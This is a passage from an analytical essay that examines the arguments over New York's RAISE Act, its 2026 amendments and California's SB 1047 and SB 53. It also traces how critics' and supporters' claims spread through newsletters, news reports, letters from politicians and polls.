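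Salib wrote that RAISE and SB 1047 applied only to companies spending over $100 million on training. He added that very few startups had that much to spend on computing, and that those could "probably afford to write down and follow a safety plan". His description of the threshold is a fair summary of RAISE, but it leaves out SB 1047's separate $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. His claim about startups is plausible, but RAISE required more than a plan. A startup that had spent $110 million on a model might have had to keep it off the market, which would cost far more than writing a document.

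Frazier had also argued that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Salib called this an objection one could make to any law, since any given fine hurts a small company more. But a fine set as a percentage largely avoids the problem, and RAISE had used one in March. Salib also mistakenly gave the penalties as "between $10 and $30 million", which made the bill sound harsher than it was, because those figures were maximums.

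Frazier's complaint about vague words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" was fair but not decisive. Salib pointed out that flexible standards suit a technology for which nobody yet knows the best precautions. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

### Supporters who wanted more

Mowshowitz strongly supported RAISE but called it "insufficient on its own" and noted that the fines would not grow with the damage. A reader regretted the loss of the whistleblower protections, which had covered employees as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. An essay on an effective altruism forum argued that the bill protected corporate interests and did too little to prevent a catastrophe. It called for mandatory independent assessments, a stronger version of the audits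 that legislators had removed.

In December 2025, as Governor Hochul considered the bill, another supporter published a long appeal to New Yorkers. It asked them to call her office and urge her not to cut RAISE down to SB 53's terms. The writer listed seven advantages over the California law:

- the ban on deploying dangerous models
- a test based on computing costs, which could reach a company with no revenue
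- the rule on distilled models
- the rule that passed duties on to whoever bought a model
- the 72-hour deadline
- a broader definition of an incident
- higher fines

The appeal acknowledged that SB 53 set a lower threshold for casualties and that RAISE might not reach companies based in California. But it wrongly assumed that RAISE would not affect a company that never deployed its model. The duty to report incidents did not depend on deployment, and under the June text a company's own use of a model could count as deployment.

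### What the governor signed and what changed

Hochul approved the June bill on 19 December, the date BillTrack50 gives for her approval memo. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, introduced the agreed changes on 8 January, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The Center for AI Safety had explained in June that governors often use chapter amendments to "tweak language". The New York State Assembly's amendment instead repealed the whole article and replaced it with one largely modeled on SB 53.

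| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, or a distillation costing over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Catastrophe threshold | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion, in a single incident |
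| Dangerous models | May not deploy | No ban; must follow its own published framework |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Only the 72-hour deadline remains unchanged among the seven advantages in the December appeal. The maximum fine is still higher than California's for repeat violations, but no longer for a first violation. The amended law also narrows the definition of an incident. The June bill would have required a company to report stolen model weights if the theft showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Under the amended law, the theft must lead to death or injury, as in SB 53.

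Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* told clients that the core transparency requirements were "largely intact" and that fewer companies would have the additional duties. Whether a company benefited depends on its finances. A lab with no revenue that had spent $300 million on frontier models would have had all the duties in the June bill, but now has only a few. Transformer had praised the June bill for probably covering a company of this sort, Ilya Sutskever's startup Safe Superintelligence. The June bill did not cover a company with $2 billion in revenue and a frontier model that cost $60 million to train, but such a company now has all the duties.

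Some startups also gained duties. A startup with little revenue that trains the same $60 million model now has much the same light duties as under SB 53. Mowshowitz's "exactly zero" and Salib's $100 million both refer to a test that New York no longer uses.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, lists the computing threshold among the amendment's changes, but the figure of 10^26 operations had been in the bill since March 2025. The amendment removed the cost test that went with it.

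### Which arguments still matter

The amendments ended the argument over the $5 million floor, because a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. They also removed the ban and the duty to have "appropriate" safeguards, which resolved the open-source developers' best objection and most of Frazier's complaint about vague terms. Mowshowitz's two loosest descriptions became accurate, because RAISE is now a transparency law and "deploy" means giving a model to somebody outside the company.

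Fixed fines can no longer hurt small developers because they apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. Frazier's other objection, that the fines might be too small for large companies, is now stronger.

The practical case for federal rules is weaker because a company that follows SB 53 will already have done most of what New York requires. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows how closely the two laws' definitions match. The argument in principle remains, since two states still set rules for companies that operate nationwide.

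The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave too much authority to state agencies. That objection fits the amended law better than the original bill. The June text let the attorney general sue and required developers to send documents to the state, but it gave no agency the power to write rules. The amended law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write them. The office may consider requiring more reporting or publication, including information about what happened after an incident.

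This office is also the largest remaining difference from SB 53. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with it, renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Privately held companies must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. New York also requires slightly more in a safety framework. It must describe in detail how the company "handles" each risk, while California's law requires a description of how the company "approaches" them.

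The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests. The office's first anonymized report is not due until 2028. Until then, outsiders will have to judge the law mainly by what companies publish, most of which will be the same material they already publish for California.

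## What reporters took from the two sides

If a newsletter explainer changes a news report, the reporter may cite it, correct a story after reading it, or say later that it helped. Similar wording is much weaker evidence of influence, because reporters and newsletter writers read the same bill and called the same people. In The Nation, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) answered Andreessen Horowitz by saying that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty". Other defenders used the same line, but anyone could have found it in the bill. The Voice of San Francisco took its description of the attorney general's powers from a statement by Wiener's office and credited the office. Without that credit, a reader could easily have guessed the wrong source.

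### From Andreessen Horowitz to OpenAI

The most detailed claim about influence concerns the critics. In their joint article, Lovely and Transformer wrote that Andreessen Horowitz started misleading claims about SB 1047, which were then "laundered through other, more reputable people" until they passed for fact. They said the claims went from the firm to Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress, Nancy Pelosi and finally OpenAI. The firm had been arguing against the bill since at least June 2024, and the others' essay, letters and statements date from August. These documents support the later steps much better than the earlier ones.

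Andreessen Horowitz repeated its objections in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Li's (2024) essay, published in Fortune four days later, did not mention the firm but made similar arguments. The firm warned that businesses could suddenly lose access to a model they relied on, and Li warned that people would hesitate to build on programs that might be deleted. She also wrote about harm to "little tech", in quotation marks, the firm's label for the startups it said it was defending.

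But Li opposed the bill before the August letter, as Goldman had listed her among its critics in Fortune on 15 July. The firm might still have influenced her through its open letter in June. She could also have reached this view herself or heard it from colleagues, since many academics who worked with open models shared it.

Lovely reported in The Nation that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's billion-dollar AI startup, and that this "context" was missing from Fortune. The joint article went further and said Li had failed to disclose the investment. Fortune's note about her called her a computer scientist known as the "Godmother of AI" and did not mention a company. Readers should have been told, since the investor was campaigning against the bill she was criticizing. Neither article shows whether Li or her editors left it out. The investment gave Li a reason to agree with the firm,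 but it isn't evidence that her argument came from the firm. In its report on the veto, Fortune (2024) did name the startup, World Labs, and said it had raised $230 million.

It is just as uncertain whether Li's essay influenced Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter that Lofgren sent to Wiener on 7 August, the day after Li's essay. Lofgren wrote that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build on a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". This is close to Li's argument, but Lofgren's footnotes cite neither Li nor Andreessen Horowitz. They cite an academic paper on open models, a federal report, a Google research post and a news story about Meta. One day is also very little time for a congressional office to turn an essay into a three-page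 letter, though Lofgren could have added a paragraph at the end.

Lofgren could have heard the argument from industry without Li's help, or relied on the academic work she cited. In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that their staff constantly talked about AI risks with academics, civil society, companies, open-source developers and venture capital, but they did not name any firm. Lovely reported that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital.

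On 15 August eight House Democrats, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill. The joint article accused them of repeating falsehoods, but its example was their claim about guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, and did not concern open source or kill switches. Lofgren signed both this letter and one of 7 August, and the sentence the article quoted was clearly carried over from the earlier letter, where it appears in almost identical form.

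On open source, Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quoted the House members as saying it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products". Many critics had been making the broader objection since the spring that developers shouldn't be responsible for other people's uses. Lovely wrote that the House letter had prominently cited Li's essay, in a passage Scott Alexander later quoted on Astral Codex Ten. If so, her essay influenced what the members wrote, or at least how they defended it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that the members' arguments "clearly echo" those of industry, but his only evidence was the resemblance.

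The link to Pelosi is much clearer. *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024) linked to Lofgren's letter, the House members' letter and Li's essay. In it, Pelosi recommended Li to anyone looking for "a better path". Ten days later, Fortune (2024) wrote that Pelosi and her colleagues "side with" Li. The statement shows which sources Pelosi wanted to be seen relying on, but she may have had other reasons for opposing the bill. Politico had reported that Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's House seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

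The last link, to OpenAI, is also documented, in the company's letter to Wiener on 21 August (OpenAI, 2024). The letter quoted Lofgren twice and cited the opposition of Pelosi and other members of California's delegation. It did not mention Li or the shutdown duty, and its only comment on open source was that the federal government is better placed to balance open and closed models. The claim that Lovely and Transformer were tracing was therefore missing from the letter, and OpenAI relied on the politicians' opposition instead. OpenAI wrote that the politicians had warned of "significant unintended consequences". Li had used the same words, but they are so common in politics that this proves little.

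OpenAI had also probably made up its mind before Pelosi spoke. According to Lovely's article in The Nation, a company spokeswoman criticized the bill in The New York Times on a Wednesday, apparently 14 August. That was one day before the House letter and two days before Pelosi's statement. The spokeswoman made the same argument as the later letter, that serious AI risks are a matter of national security and should be left to the federal government.

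The joint article said that OpenAI's letter made few actual arguments and cited the politicians' opposition "as reason to veto the bill". The letter noted that the politicians had urged a veto, but OpenAI did not ask for one itself. Its main argument was about who should regulate, not what the bill required. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was nearly true, since OpenAI's objection to the bill's enforcement was that a state would carry it out.

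Lofgren, too, had stopped using the kill-switch argument by then. In their letter of 19 August, she and Eshoo acknowledged that the bill had improved and argued instead that it would encourage developers to keep their models closed. The latest amendments had limited the shutdown duty to models a developer controls, and they attached a staff memo on those amendments. The amendments are a likelier reason for their new argument than anything a newsletter published.

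Li's essay also spread in ways that Lovely and Transformer did not describe. The state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), which had opposed the bill for months and was looking for allies, promoted the essay to its members on 9 August. The German technology site Heise summarized her kill-switch argument in *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, and the libertarian magazine Reason quoted her on academic research in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. All three named her as the source. On 15 August, Fortune's opinion pages also ran an essay supporting the bill, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (Fortune, 2024).

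### What news reports told their readers

In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a Lawfare podcast after the veto (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Dean Ball said that much of the debate had taken place on Twitter and Substack, and that conventional media "came in much later". A reporter assigned to the story in July could therefore have found several long newsletter guides already written, for and against the bill.

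Four of the longer articles from that summer show few signs of this: Goldman's report for Fortune, Lovely's article for The Nation, Transformer's report on the industry's campaign, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The table compares how they handled three disputed parts of the bill.

| Article (2024) | Which models it said were covered | Shutdown duty | Perjury | Disputed claims |
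|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early July | Those costing over $100 million to train | Not mentioned | Quoted Wiener's denial that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Took Wiener's side |
| Goldman, 15 July | Over $100 million and a high level of computing | Not mentioned | Mentioned but not explained | Mostly quoted both sides |
| The Markup, 12 August | Over $100 million or a high level of computing | Not mentioned | Explained as lying about a model's design or testing | Explained where the jail claim came from |
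| Lovely, 15 August | At least $100 million and more computing than any known model | Mentioned, with Wiener's assurance about open models | Not explained | Tested several, once by quoting the bill |

None of the four articles names Mowshowitz, Ball or any other newsletter writer. The reporters relied mostly on interviews and letters. Goldman quoted two AI company employees and the teacher Andrew Ng, alongside Wiener and one of the bill's sponsors. The Markup interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill. It also reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to legislators.

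The Markup's article made the bill sound broader than it was, an error that checking the bill would have caught. The article said the bill covered new models that passed the cost "or" computing threshold, but a new model had to pass both.

All four articles also left out heavy fine-tuning, for which the bill set no minimum cost until 19 August. Lovely mocked Andreessen Horowitz's concern for startups by saying that the bill applied "only" to models costing at least $100 million to train. The firm's letter of 2 August was more accurate on this point than his article.

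Goldman's report in Fortune includes the clearest example of a defender's reply reaching a mainstream publication. She cited Wiener's open letter of 1 July, which got attention because he was the bill's author, and relayed his mistaken claim that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. Goldman also quoted Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, as saying that officials "could move the threshold up or down". This was true of the computing threshold, but she did not add that they could not lower the $100 million minimum.

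Shorter reports had less room for definitions. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported that companies would have to ensure that their systems "can be shut down", but didn't specify which copies, although the official text did by then. GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”* quoted a critic who thought the bill "seems to assume" that developers could control modified versions of their models. The critic's caution was sensible because the wording had been unclear for much of the year.

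Some publications gave readers a way to check the claims they reported. A report copied on Techyes explained that legislators had replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and printed OpenAI's letter in full. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, described the amendments about models "controlled by the developer" in the same commentary as Li's objections. Mowshowitz did much the same in his guides, although nothing suggests that these publications got the idea from him.

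The only visible correction in this group came on the Lawfare podcast, where Ball, a critic of the bill, corrected the host, law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein said he had read SB 1047 as basically banning advanced open models, partly because of the kill switch. Ball told him that the drafters had removed that duty for open models, and Rozenshtein accepted this and credited them for it. Kevin Frazier added that anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have to be able to shut down their own version. Ball still did not see how open models that were much more capable could comply with the bill, but he did not accept the kill switch as the reason.

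These articles are a small sample, chosen partly because they deal with the disputed claims, so they cannot show how the press as a whole covered the bill. Reporters may also learn from a guide without mentioning it. Nobody in the dispute has pointed to a study of the explainers' effect on news coverage. Such a study would be difficult because legislators kept amending the clauses that the explainers discussed. Mowshowitz's August guide came out one day after the official text changed. If reporters described the shutdown duty more accurately afterward, they might have read his guide, the amendments or a press release from Wiener.

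At least one news report on the later bills cited a newsletter directly. The September 2025 report, on Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, quoted Ball's newsletter praising the bill's drafters for their restraint. TechCrunch also quoted him. Ball's approval was news because he was a former opponent, whereas Mowshowitz's support for an AI safety bill would have surprised nobody. This suggests one reason reporters might overlook a defender's guide even if it is accurate.

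Other reports on SB 53 and the RAISE Act were as uneven as the reports on SB 1047. The article that correctly described SB 53's lighter duties for smaller companies credited Politico, not a newsletter. ASIS International still described audits that legislators had cut from the RAISE Act.

### Newsletters that reached readers directly

Newsletter writers could reach the public without reporters. In April 2024, Tyler Cowen printed Ball's email on Marginal Revolution without adding his own argument, and linked to Ball's newsletter. Ball wrote that SB 1047 would make developers "guarantee", under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee the same about their computers.

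That was an exaggeration, since the certificate was optional and did not require a guarantee. Ball did not quote the bill in the email, so Cowen's readers would have had to look elsewhere to learn this. Ball's other example was better. He asked whether using GPT-4 to write a phishing email against a city's wastewater plant would count as a hazardous capability, and answered "quite possibly so".

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* is the best evidence that an explainer changed anyone's mind. Alexander wrote that he began as a skeptic because he generally distrusted California's legislature and people on Twitter were saying the bill would ban open-source AI. After reading Mowshowitz, he concluded that it was "actually a pretty good bill" that people had misrepresented. He adopted Mowshowitz's main corrections and said they had mattered to him, which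 is a clearer record than most readers leave. But Alexander already took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, so he was easier to persuade than most skeptics.

Alexander also recommended both of Mowshowitz's spring articles. His own summary was much shorter than either. He listed three kinds of catastrophe and said the bill was "just about nukes and hacking the power grid", leaving out the catch-all for other harms of comparable severity. He also wrote that the third kind applied only if the AI "becomes sentient or something", but the bill required only that it act autonomously.

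On open models, he told readers that the bill "specifically says" the shutdown duty applied only to copies still in the company's possession. In a footnote, he admitted that the wording was a little ambiguous, and he wrongly said that the "person" it mentioned meant a corporation. He added that Wiener's office had confirmed the narrower meaning when Asterisk asked. The correction therefore depended partly on the bill's author. The office's answer was good evidence of what Wiener intended, but it did not settle how a court would read the text.

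Alexander conceded some points to the critics. He thought the bill should clarify its rules on derivative models and its duty to refrain from risky training. He expected it to eventually stop companies from publishing the most dangerous models, which he said sounded good to him. He also asked whether a model had committed a cyberattack if a criminal used it to write a phishing email and then blew up a power plant with the stolen password. This is nearly Ball's example, but Alexander attributed the worry only to "other people". He might have taken it from Ball, from Mowshowitz's discussion of the critics, or from someone else who thought of it independently.

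After the veto, Alexander published the supporters' account of the campaign on Astral Codex Ten and disclosed a personal connection. Before the bill existed, someone had asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. A few months later, she heard that the senator had taken what she said seriously. Alexander called this "part of the story behind SB 1047" and added that The New York Times traced the idea to gatherings Wiener had attended in San Francisco. He drew the rest of the post from anonymous sources who supported the bill.

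The connection is slight, and it does not make his reading of any clause less accurate. But he had not mentioned it in the spring, when he presented himself as a skeptic persuaded by the evidence. He does not say when he learned of it, so he may not have known at the time. By the autumn he was calling the bill's supporters "our side".

### Writers who reported and argued

Lovely and Transformer both reported on SB 1047 and argued for it. For The Nation, Lovely interviewed the bill's sponsors, a Microsoft lobbyist and an unnamed industry lobbyist. Transformer used a legislative committee's list of supporters and opponents to test the claim that the bill was a plot by the leading AI companies. It found that Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, IBM opposed it outright and Meta had "concerns". This was useful evidence that readers could look up.

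The two also asked Andreessen Horowitz for comment on their joint article and said they received no reply. The article did not present the strongest case against the bill, but it named Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee as critics who argued in good faith, which helped readers who wanted to find that case.

They were less careful about motive. In The Nation, Lovely wrote that people at Andreessen Horowitz had "brazenly lied", and the joint article's title begins with "lies". To show that a statement was a lie, they needed evidence that the speaker knew it was false. For the shutdown duty, they offered Wiener's account of what he had meant, but the text was ambiguous at the time. The firm's financial interest makes it reasonable to suspect dishonesty, but its people may also have misread the bill in their own favor and believed their reading.

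Readers can also mistake the same writers for a larger number of sources. Lovely criticized Li's essay and her missing disclosure, first in The Nation and then in the joint article, and Alexander quoted him on both points after the veto. Someone who read all three pieces might think that three publications had investigated the matter separately, when much of the material came from one reporter. Lovely and Transformer accused the critics of something similar, but this case is milder because Alexander credited the passage and the joint article named both of its authors.

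Ball also combined the two roles, analyzing the bill in his newsletter, campaigning against it in public and appearing as an expert on podcasts. He disclosed his affiliations and his support for open-source AI, so readers could take them into account when judging his analysis. By the summer of 2024, nearly all the people who had read SB 1047 most closely had an opinion about it. Reporters who quote writers like Ball should say which side they were on, but they have no reason to avoid them.

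### The polls

Supporters often said that Californians wanted SB 1047. In his post after the veto, Alexander cited a poll, with wording both sides had agreed on, in which 62 percent favored the bill and 25 percent opposed it. He reported strong support among Democrats, Republicans, young and old people, and technology workers. He did not name the pollster or say who had negotiated the wording.

According to Alexander, supporters arranged this poll in response to one that opponents had released. He called the opponents' poll biased and parodied its question as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would create a "GIANT BUREAUCRACY". He linked to the actual wording but did not give the result. His complaint may well have been justified, but readers could not judge from the parody how slanted the question was, or tell from his post how much the different wording had affected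 the answers.

Supporters had also used a more favorable number. In July, Transformer reported that 77 percent of Californians supported the bill in polls, and in August Gandhi told the House members that 77 percent of "likely California voters" backed it. Neither named the pollster or quoted the question. If both meant the same poll, Gandhi was defending the amended bill with answers given before the August amendments. He also told the members that their opposition was in "stark contrast" to what their constituents wanted. A statewide figure cannot show what those constituents wanted, because each member represents one district, and Lofgren's covers much of Silicon Valley.

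The drop from 77 percent to 62 could mean that the earlier question was friendlier to the bill, although the two polls may also have differed in their dates and samples. Most voters had presumably never read SB 1047, so they were reacting to the pollster's description of it. The 62 to 25 result is the most credible of these figures because opponents had a say in the question. It suggests that most Californians liked the general idea of the bill when they heard a fair description, which a legislator could reasonably consider. It doesn't show whether the bill's critics had read it correctly.
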